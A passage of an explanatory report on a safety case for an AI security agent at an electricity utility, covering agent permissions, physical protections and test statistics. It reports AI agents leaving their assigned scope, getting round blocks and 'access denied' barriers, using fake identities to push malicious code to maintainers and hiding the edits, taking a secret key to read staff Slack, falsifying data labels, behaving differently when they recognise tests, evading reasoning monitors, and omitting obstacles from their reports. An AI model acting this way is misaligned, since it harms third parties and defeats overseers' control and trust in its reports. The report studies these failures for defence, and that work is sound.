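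The agencies want a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity. Otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether the agent or an engineer changed a firewall rule.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, goes further. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the guidance to 1 May 2026 and describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence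 alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In one of its examples, an agent that installs patches can write to almost any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Narrower permissions would have prevented this even if the agent had seen nothing wrong with the request. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, since an attacker can then exploit an outdated approval.

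Read strictly, the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks prevents the utility from letting an agent install patches in a substation, as it wants to do. The utility could reply that enough limits make a task low-risk, but it would then need evidence that the limits work. High-level advice gives little help with this. Thapa and colleagues observe that principles such as human oversight often do not tell operators how to escalate a decision or roll back a change while the service keeps running.

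### Protection that works without the agent

A pressure relief valve on a boiler opens when the steam pushes harder than the spring holding it shut. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it. Neither has software, so no agent can disable it or change its settings over a network.

Larger plants use safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, controller and valves and shut down a process when a reading crosses a limit. According to LMU's *Safety Systems* (2026), a set of lecture notes, these systems act only when needed and rarely change, while the ordinary control system runs continuously and changes often. Engineers give the two systems separate hardware, software, networks and staff so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

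Protection relays have a similar role on the electricity grid. They isolate a faulty section so that the rest can keep running, as Mission Critical's *DNV Recommended Practice defends power grid substations from cyberattacks* explains. A relay that measures the current itself can open its breaker without the control room, the gateway or the agent. But a modern relay is a small computer, and *Protecting critical power infrastructure* (2026) lists digital relays among the equipment a cyberattack could compromise. If the agent can install a relay's software, the relay offers no independent protection against the agent.

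Attackers have already targeted this kind of protection. Triton, in 2017, was the first publicly known malware designed to target safety instrumented systems, according to ISA's *The Impact of Safety Instrumented System Isolation*, which attributes the attack to a lack of clear standards for separating networks. Yet companies are connecting more of these systems to networks. Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) notes that an international standard has required security risk assessments for them since 2016, but that companies commonly leave the matter to their IT departments. The utility should trace the cables to its relays before claiming that the relays are independent.

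Physical protection is also limited because it usually works by switching something off, which matters more to an electricity distributor than to a chemical works. A chemical reactor is generally safer once it has stopped. Relays on an electricity network can prevent electrocution and fire but cannot keep the supply on, and a relay that opens a breaker to protect a person beside a fallen line also cuts off a resident on a ventilator.

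The last defence against a long blackout is therefore people who can work the breakers by hand. Ukraine's crews had to do this in 2015 after attackers flooded call centres with traffic and loaded malicious software that cut communications with field equipment, according to Siemens' *Cybersecurity in digital substations*. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose these skills. The utility's figure of 45 minutes per substation is only an assumption until crews have tested it, preferably at night and without help from the control room.

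### Designing out the worst outcomes

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed a method for deciding where physical protection is worth the expense. Oberhaus (2025) writes in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* that the method began when the laboratory realised nobody could patch every flaw in the country's energy systems. Engineers using it assume that a skilled attacker will get in, and decide what damage must still be impossible.

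*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes CCE as a four-phase method that assumes the attacker already has every password and full access, understands the equipment and has plenty of resources. In the first phase, a team of engineers and security staff lists the events that would cripple the organisation and ranks them by consequence. In the second, the team maps the systems behind each event and looks for places where people trust something that nobody has checked. In the third, it works out what an attacker would need to cause the event, including documents and spare equipment to practise on. In the fourth, it makes the event impossible or, failing that, harder to cause and easier to recover from.

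The team ranks events by giving each one 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on criteria such as the area affected, the length of the outage, the spread of the compromised equipment and safety. Suppose the utility adds up the points for two events on these four criteria. A bad patch that freezes relays in every substation scores 5 on each, or 20 in total. A gateway that stays isolated while a line is down scores 5 on safety and 1 on each of the others, or 8 in total. The second event could kill someone despite its low total, so the utility should treat any event with a 5 for safety as one of the worst.

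Freeman and colleagues distinguish protections, which make an event impossible to cause by computer, from mitigations, which help people detect, contain or recover from it. In their example, a computer-controlled pump fills a tank, and an attacker who takes over the computer could make the tank overflow. A separate float switch, which the attacker cannot reach through the network, prevents this by cutting the pump's power when the liquid gets too high.

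The utility can apply the same idea to its relays by fitting each relay cabinet with a key switch that blocks new software and settings until an engineer turns it. A bad patch can then reach only one substation at a time, and the engineer can test the relay there before driving to the next substation. However, updates take longer this way. If one crew updates four substations a day, the last of the 200 keeps its old flaw for 50 days. That delay uses up part of the head start on attackers that justified using the agent.

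A second device could slow remote switching. Suppose each gateway serves 100 breakers, and an intruder could open all of them in 30 seconds. The utility adds a simple circuit, with no network connection, that passes only two opening commands a minute. Opening all 100 would now take 50 minutes. The relays would still open breakers instantly when they detect a fault, because their signals bypass the gateway. Staff sometimes need to disconnect many customers quickly to keep the grid stable, so the control room would need a hard-wired key to override the circuit. Freeman and colleagues caution that any design change can introduce new risks, so this one would need its own hazard analysis.

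Evidence that the method works comes largely from its inventors. Oberhaus, writing for the laboratory, says the first trial succeeded and fundamentally changed how the utility Florida Power and Light ran its digital systems. In a later study of a gas company, the team narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline and digital equipment to a handful of compressor stations and devices that needed better security. The laboratory has carried out more than 35 such training and security projects, but the article gives no measure of how much safer the companies became. It is easier to check that a float switch works, because an engineer can fill the tank and watch the pump stop.

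### The utility's limits, action by action

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Nobody has good figures for likelihood, so the utility uses an action's worst consequence instead when deciding whether to allow it.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Worst consequence | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and exported readings | A leak cannot be undone | An outsider learns how the network is laid out | None |
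| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, in minutes | An employee cannot work | None, up to five laptops at once |
| Disable an ordinary office account | Yes, in minutes | An employee cannot log in | None, up to five accounts at once |
| Disable the account of an on-call engineer or control-room operator | Yes, but perhaps too late | Nobody can respond to a fallen line | Duty manager, after arranging cover |
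| Patch an office server | Usually, from a backup | Billing stops for a day | IT engineer |
| Isolate a gateway | The connection, yes; an injury, no | Someone touches a line that staff cannot switch off | Control-room operator, who does it personally, one gateway at a time |
| Probe a live substation controller | Perhaps only by a site visit | The controller freezes | Forbidden; the agent uses a test bench |
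| Change a relay's software or settings | Only by a site visit | A line stays live without protection and kills someone | Forbidden; engineers do it by hand |

The second and third rows are safe only if the lists of machines and accounts are correct. An office laptop that an engineer also uses to configure gateways belongs in a stricter row, as does an ordinary account whose owner joins the on-call rota next week.

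An isolated gateway might also stay isolated because the command to reconnect it cannot get through. A timer inside the gateway can solve this by restoring the connection after 15 minutes unless the operator renews the isolation. This might let an intruder back in, but the limit on switching commands would slow the intruder down.

### When an attack outpaces the approver

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that human approval can come too late. In its example, a smart grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. The paper proposes that people design the limits on the system's actions in advance and use its records to check those actions afterwards.

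The example utility already approves actions on laptops in advance. It can do this for any action whose worst consequence is tolerable at any time and in any weather. Actions on a gateway fail that test, because whoever approved them last month could not have known about tonight's storm.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems for the most dangerous actions. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe their grid scenario as stylised and do not measure the speed of real attacks. They also say that current practice would typically forbid an automated defence from changing relay protection or operating switches without human authorisation. Where equipment must act within a fraction of a second, relays already do so without AI. An agent built on a language model could not replace them, because it may take several seconds to write out its next step.

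Attacks also have slow stages. Months before the 2015 blackouts, one Ukrainian power company found an intruder in its office network. Freeman and colleagues report that the company failed to remove the intruder's access, but they think it may have escaped the final attack because it had made the intruder's work harder. An agent that isolates laptops within seconds would be most useful at that stage, when its mistakes would do little harm.

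The final stage may still take only seconds. Without the circuit that slows switching, an intruder could open all 100 breakers before the operator had finished reading. The circuit would limit the intruder to four breakers during the two minutes that the operator has to respond. If the utility cannot fit such a circuit, it must either trust the agent with the gateway or accept that it will sometimes lose 20 substations to an attacker.

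### Tired and trusting approvers

An operator who approves every request adds delay but no safety. Thapa and colleagues identify automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a long-standing problem that persuasive AI makes worse. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that false alarms distract operators and can lead them to make further errors. The utility therefore has reason to expect bad approvals, but it cannot tell from these sources how often its own operators will make them.

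The utility can test whether operators approve requests wrongly by planting some that an alert operator should refuse, such as one to isolate a gateway while a crew depends on it. The test would run on a simulator connected to the usual screen, so that a wrong approval harmed nobody. If operators refused all 50 planted requests in a year, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Operators who knew they were being tested might also be more careful than usual.

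Sending operators fewer approval requests would help. An operator who gets two a month can call a crew before answering, but one who gets 30 a shift will start approving them out of habit. ASD's ACSC and its partners also insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise the agent could label a serious action as routine, perhaps in good faith. A large change could also go through without approval if the agent split it into pieces that each fell below the threshold, which is another reason to limit the total change it can make.

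None of this makes operator approval reliable enough to be the only barrier against a death, so the one-gateway limit and the timer still apply after the operator approves. How much protection two imperfect barriers provide together depends on whether the same cause could defeat both, and the confidence calculation has to account for this.

### An agent that gets past the boundary

Companies usually design computer permissions for employees, most of whom would not know how to bypass them and would be fired for trying. An agent that is good at finding flaws may treat a blocked route as a problem to solve, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend regularly testing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval of its actions. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a boundary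 that holds in a test might still fail in use.

The consequence-driven method is a better starting point because its premise is that the attacker has every password. An agent with all of them could read the utility's email and disable every office account, which would be bad but survivable. It still could not send a command back through the one-way link or turn a key in a relay cabinet. This argument does not depend on how capable the agent is, so a more capable model would not weaken it.

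This protection depends on there being no other way in. A supplier may have left a modem in a substation for remote maintenance, or an engineer may have connected a laptop to both networks. People can also carry the agent's work across the gap. If the agent writes a relay patch and an engineer installs it by hand at one substation, the key switch protects only the other 199. The utility should accept relay software only from the relay's maker, check the maker's digital signature on a computer that the agent cannot reach, and test the patch on a bench first. The agent can still find the flaw and tell engineers which patch they need.

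These restrictions remove much of the expected benefit of an autonomous defender. The agent can contain an intruder in the office network within seconds, but in the substations it can only advise. ASD's ACSC and its partners favour widening an agent's powers in stages as experience grows, and each expansion would need new approval. At a utility that could not fit key switches or a one-way link, the premise would depend on software restrictions, and the case for giving the agent any power near the substations would be much weaker.

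### What a monitor adds

Monitoring is meant to show that a limit has failed while there is still time to stop the agent or undo what it did. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, so Thapa and colleagues measure the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff contain it, including the time staff take to understand the alarm and agree on a response. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June came roughly a month after staff had seen an agent online, and it did not end the test.

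A lack of alarms proves little by itself. The agent may have behaved well, or it may have done something the monitor does not check for or altered the records the monitor reads. None of the Ukrainian companies that lost power in 2015 had detected the intruders beforehand, according to Freeman and colleagues. The utility should keep the logs where the agent cannot write to them and occasionally stage forbidden actions, such as an attempt to isolate a sixth laptop. If a staged action raises no alarm, the earlier months without alarms are no longer evidence that the agent stayed within its limits.

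## Evidence that the agent stays within its assigned scope

Even with the limits on its authority, the example utility's agent can read office files, patch servers and look things up on the internet. It could therefore also open payroll records, change a server that belongs to another department or attack a supplier's website. The third premise of the safety case is that the agent does not do such things. No key switch or one-way link guarantees this, so the utility needs evidence about how the agent behaves.

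### What counts as leaving scope

The agent's scope covers both the systems it may access and what it may do to them. If it may scan the billing server but not change it, installing a patch there is a breach, even if the patch works. If the control room's network is out of scope, trying to enter it is also a breach, even if the firewall blocks the attempt, because the agent may get through next time.

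AISI counts a model as cheating if it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

Good scores for obedience, competence or refusing harmful requests are weak evidence that an agent will stay within its scope. An obedient agent does what people tell it to do even when they are wrong, so it will change relay settings outside its scope if a tired engineer asks. A clumsy agent can crash the billing system without leaving its scope, and greater skill gives an agent more ways to leave. Refusing harmful requests protects against criminals who ask the model for help, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a task that OpenAI had given them.

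### OpenAI's tests of restraint

The Hugging Face breach began with exercises from a collection called ExploitGym. OpenAI later turned some of the hardest ones into a test of whether a model stays within its assigned target. It planted a second hidden string, or flag, outside that target, in places such as an internal package registry with a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator. Reaching the second flag takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier exercises. Such an out-of-scope target is called a honeypot, and OpenAI expects a well-aligned model to leave it alone without an explicit ban, no matter how often the model fails at the assigned problem.

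According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypots in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed without cheating. A utility would want an agent that can't solve a problem to fail this way. OpenAI had reported 56% for Sol two days earlier, and its launch page gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. All these figures are for the models without the safeguards that customers get.

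OpenAI ran several other tests of restraint. In one, a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. Sol retried a similar command or looked for a way round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model met a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" message. Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in this test were mostly low, but the 19% still matters to a utility, because most of its computers would use an error message to signal that the agent should stop.

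The test closest to everyday work used 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its last turn and had the new model continue from there, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. A monitor then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on the staff Slack. An agent at the utility might similarly take an engineer's password to finish a repair.

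### AISI's supply-chain simulation

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. AISI tested whether models would do this without being asked. It gave them difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and the tools, so no attack could reach a real system. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

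GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 AISI runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when AISI made the ban more explicit. The 12% is well below 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the test or count different behaviour. The utility should at least state what is out of scope as well as what is in scope, although the two remaining cases show that clear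 instructions do not always work.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither Sol nor GPT-5.5 ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent at a utility could make the same mistake with an out-of-office message. The rule that approval must come from a named person should therefore cover these requests too, and silence or an automatic reply should count as a refusal.

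### Nineteen actions on the live internet

AISI had reason to build that simulation because agents had recently behaved this way in its own tests. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had real internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had again switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

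In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI warns that several cases came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on alert people because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the agent.

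The agents' instructions identified the simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds, according to OpenAI. But nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet for the attack or to leave real people alone. A mistake in some of the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to exceed its scope to solve the exercise. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs agents exceeded their scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

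### Why Astra can pass one test and fail another

| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots | Attacking a forbidden target near the assigned one | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's blocked commands | Retrying or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI's warnings | Getting round a barrier such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI's coding tasks | Conduct a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
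| AISI's simulation | Completing an attack through outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra does better than Sol in every row but the last, where it does much worse. These results are compatible because the honeypots and the simulation gave the models different opportunities to exceed their scope. The honeypot was a weak machine close to the target, and attacking it was the kind of cheating that had led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on honeypots built to imitate this test, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone, but not everything else outside its scope.

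Skill may explain part of the difference. AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, and a model that tries to take over an open-source project but lacks the skill will complete few. Sol might therefore have looked more restrained than it was. The two organisations also simulated the world differently. AISI used language models to invent plausible tool responses, and Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the 29.2% would overstate how often it would attack on a real network.

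A buyer who relied on the honeypot test would choose Astra, while one who relied on AISI's simulation would choose Sol. A test supports claims about situations like the one it contains, so the example utility has to work out which situations its agent will meet. The agent will meet both kinds if it has internet access and works near poorly protected machines. The utility could remove the agent's internet access and have engineers download the patches. OpenAI cut off internet access before it resumed training its most capable models this autumn, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

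### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the agent will carry out 50,000 tasks a year, about 137 a day, and the utility wants fewer than one serious breach a year. It runs *n* tests and sees no breach. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

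With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 500 breaches in 50,000 tasks. To support a claim of fewer than one breach a year, the utility needs a bound of 1 in 50,000, which takes about 150,000 clean tests. If one test ends in a breach, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the utility needs about 237,000 tests.

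Long tests would be expensive at that scale. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI uses to measure hacking skill. At that price, 150,000 tests would cost about $25 million. Most of the utility's tasks would be much shorter, and a developer could afford the bill more easily than an electricity distributor.

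In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that when software must almost never fail, nobody can know before it is used whether it is reliable enough, even if it is. An airliner's flight controls, for example, may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, and testing one copy for that long would take more than 100,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the quality of the design process and the record of similar products, and concluded that none of it could make up for the missing testing.

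They also showed that a record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only about one half. By the same reasoning, 150,000 tests without a breach would give the utility about a 75% chance of completing a year's 50,000 tasks without one.

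One breach in 50,000 tasks is a far easier target to test than one failure in a billion hours, so running enough tests may be feasible. It is harder to make the tests independent and representative of the real work. AISI's July runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Repeating scenarios causes a similar problem. Thirty runs of each of ten scenarios make 300 tests, but if the agent behaves the same way in every run of a scenario, the utility has effectively tested only ten cases, and the bound on the breach rate is about 26%.

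A bound calculated from one set of runs can be badly wrong if a single detail of the instructions changes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project. In 20,000 runs the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra never falsified a label. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%, which is more than ten times that bound.

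The example utility could also miss breaches because they cluster in a few difficult tasks. Suppose 500 of its 50,000 tasks are impossible by permitted means, such as fixing a relay whose maker no longer issues patches. Suppose also that the agent leaves scope only in these tasks, and does so in 12% of them, the rate in AISI's runs with unclear instructions. It would commit 60 breaches a year. But a random sample of 300 tasks would contain only about three impossible ones, so the agent would have about a 70% chance of passing all 300 tests.

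The utility would learn more by deliberately testing the impossible tasks. If routine tasks never led to a breach, 1,500 tests of impossible tasks without a breach would be enough to support a claim of fewer than one breach a year. The utility can't be sure of that, because Astra took the secret key while working on an ordinary debugging request. Still, running most of the tests where breaches are likely, and some everywhere else, would use a limited budget better than running 150,000 routine tasks.

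### When the agent recognises a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in service. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in service. Models often notice that they may be in a test. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for the work, and it does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way.

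A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may attack something it takes for a simulation. AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply-chain results. That limitation should not reassure the utility much, because a model can be wrong about what is real, as Mythos 5 was in one of Anthropic's tests. The utility's agent might see an old substation controller that still has its factory password and assume it is part of a training exercise.

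More realistic tests can make it harder for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI built its coding test from real conversations, then asked a model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model wrongly picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. In tasks where neither Astra nor Sol showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra did better merely because it recognised the test, unless it also recognised tests without saying so in its reasoning.

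The utility can hide tests in the agent's ordinary work. For example, it might put a fake file server on its live office network, label it "payroll", give it a weak password and attach an alarm. The surroundings are real, so the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested, and nobody is harmed if it breaks in. But defenders have long used such decoys against human intruders, and an agent that is good at security may recognise them.

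### Reading the agent's reasoning

Passing a test doesn't show why an agent stayed in scope. It may have left the payroll server alone because the server was out of scope, or because it suspected a trap. Testers can look for the reason in the chain of thought, the text in which most advanced models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning in runs that Astra had passed, to find cases where Astra seemed to have behaved well because it expected somebody to check. Testers can discount those passes. In AISI's simulation, testers could also see from the reasoning whether Astra had thought about scope before it attacked. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to lead it out of scope, Astra considered scope every time and still often went ahead, so those attacks can't be explained by a failure to think about scope.

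Evidence from a model's written reasoning has become weaker with the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also writes shorter reasoning, sometimes none, and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the history question in front of it, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

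That does not mean Astra hides its plans when nobody asks it to. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text. Monitors do much better when they read Astra's actions as well as its reasoning than when they read the reasoning alone. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems while doing other work, a sensitive monitor with both kinds of record caught nearly all the successful attempts. OpenAI's everyday monitoring system did less well, and sometimes gave an attempt too low a priority to page the security team.

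Researchers can also monitor a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. A small program called a classifier can learn to recognise the activation patterns that accompany a particular kind of behaviour. OpenAI already uses such classifiers to detect people misusing its models for cyberattacks, and it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. This evidence is attractive for a safety case because an agent cannot disguise its activations as easily as what it writes.

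The program is hard to train because its builders need many examples of an agent knowingly leaving its scope, and most of the examples they have are staged. The patterns it learns from these may not appear in a real breach. The utility cannot train the program itself, because developers of closed models do not let customers see the activations. For now, the utility should treat finding no signs of a breach in the agent's reasoning or activations as modest support for the test results, and should investigate anything suspicious.

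### Tests on a copy and work on a live network

AISI took more care over its test network, Zero Energy, than most companies could take over one of their own. A specialist security firm helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Help Net Security still lists many differences from a real company. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in old networks. Nobody was on duty to respond to the attack. A mistake in a router's settings also let the model reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended.

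Zero Energy measures skill, but the same differences would affect a test of scope. A tidy copy of the example utility's network would lack the shared password server, the laptop that engineers use on both networks and the spreadsheet of passwords saved in 2014. Each of these gives an agent an opportunity to leave its scope. An agent that never meets such an opportunity in the tests will pass them whether or not it would stay within scope when it had one.

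In shadow running, the agent reads live logs and real requests, but its commands go to a recorder instead of the tools, and engineers check each one against the scope. The tests are representative, but the utility can collect them only as fast as work arrives. A full year without an out-of-scope command would provide 50,000 clean tests, enough to support a claim of at most three breaches a year. Supporting a claim of at most one would take three such years. Shadow running would also miss breaches that take several steps, because an agent whose first command has no effect never gets to the second.

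Developers have much larger records. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that the company has now disclosed and no others as serious. Such a search is useful for finding past breaches, but the utility should not put 9.2 million into the 3/*n* formula, because it doesn't know how many of those agents had both a reason and an opportunity to leave their scope. All four incidents happened in tests built by one company, which again suggests that breaches cluster where conditions favor them.

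### New versions and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

By the time an agent completes three years of shadow running, its developer will be selling a different one. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

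The decision shows that tests of this kind can stop a product, even when a company is competing hard for customers. It also shows that a developer's next model may be worse than the last at staying within its limits. The statement does not include a failure rate or the standard that the model missed, so the utility cannot tell how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing or whether GPT-6 Astra passed comfortably. The utility may also need a stricter standard than OpenAI's, because a rate of overreach that annoys an office worker may be too high for an agent with access to an electricity company's servers.

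*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. The new model was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

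Under a strict reading of the statistics, the utility would have to restart its task count from zero with every version. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Shadow running would yield about 10,000 tasks in that time, and even if all of them were clean, the upper bound would still be about 15 breaches a year. A utility that always installed the latest version therefore could not support a claim of fewer than one breach a year.

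Some of the old evidence should carry over, because successive versions probably share much of their training. The utility could repeat its most revealing tests on the new version, especially the impossible tasks, and rely on the older results only if the two versions behave alike. Even then, the utility would have to judge how much weight to give the older results, and the shelved model is a reason to give them little. It is simpler to agree with the developer to keep the utility's agent on one version until the utility has tested the next. But attackers will use newer models in the meantime, so a version kept in service for three years while its record builds up may be safe to trust but too weak to find the flaws those models can exploit.

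## Evidence that the agent defends well without causing outages

The fourth premise of the safety case is that the agent reduces risk in practice. An agent can stay within its scope and still defend poorly, or stop intruders but repeatedly cut off machines by mistake. Three claims support the premise: the agent finds and stops real threats, it rarely disrupts service, and its repairs work. The example utility needs figures for all three, but most published results are about finding flaws.

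### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the largest sets of results, and nearly all the figures are self-reported. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The software's maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the reported flaws, about 12%. Most of the reports went out without review by an outside firm.

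According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed flaws include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The model also overstated how serious some flaws were. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the first month, states that people checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were high or critical. A utility with few engineers needs accurate ratings because it uses them to decide what to fix first.

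*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, an outside company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. That service leaves the checking to maintainers, so the curl result does not refute the 94.2% figure, though it shows how much work an unchecked report can create. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds them so that attackers cannot use a flaw before users have installed the patch.

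The companies in Project Glasswing also scanned their own software and found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partner data came from only 33 organisations.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a cycle in which agents find flaws, validate them, repair them and prove that the repair worked. OpenAI's own security team produced the most detailed result, using a model that the company now offers through Daybreak. In October 2026 the team's agents searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that they built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws and drafted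 a patch for each. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 had exploited a flaw other than the one assigned. The utility therefore should not close a repair ticket based only on the agent's claim of success. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* puts the number of previously unknown flaws at 588 and notes that independent verification is limited.

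| Effort | Possible flaws | Share confirmed | Share patched | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
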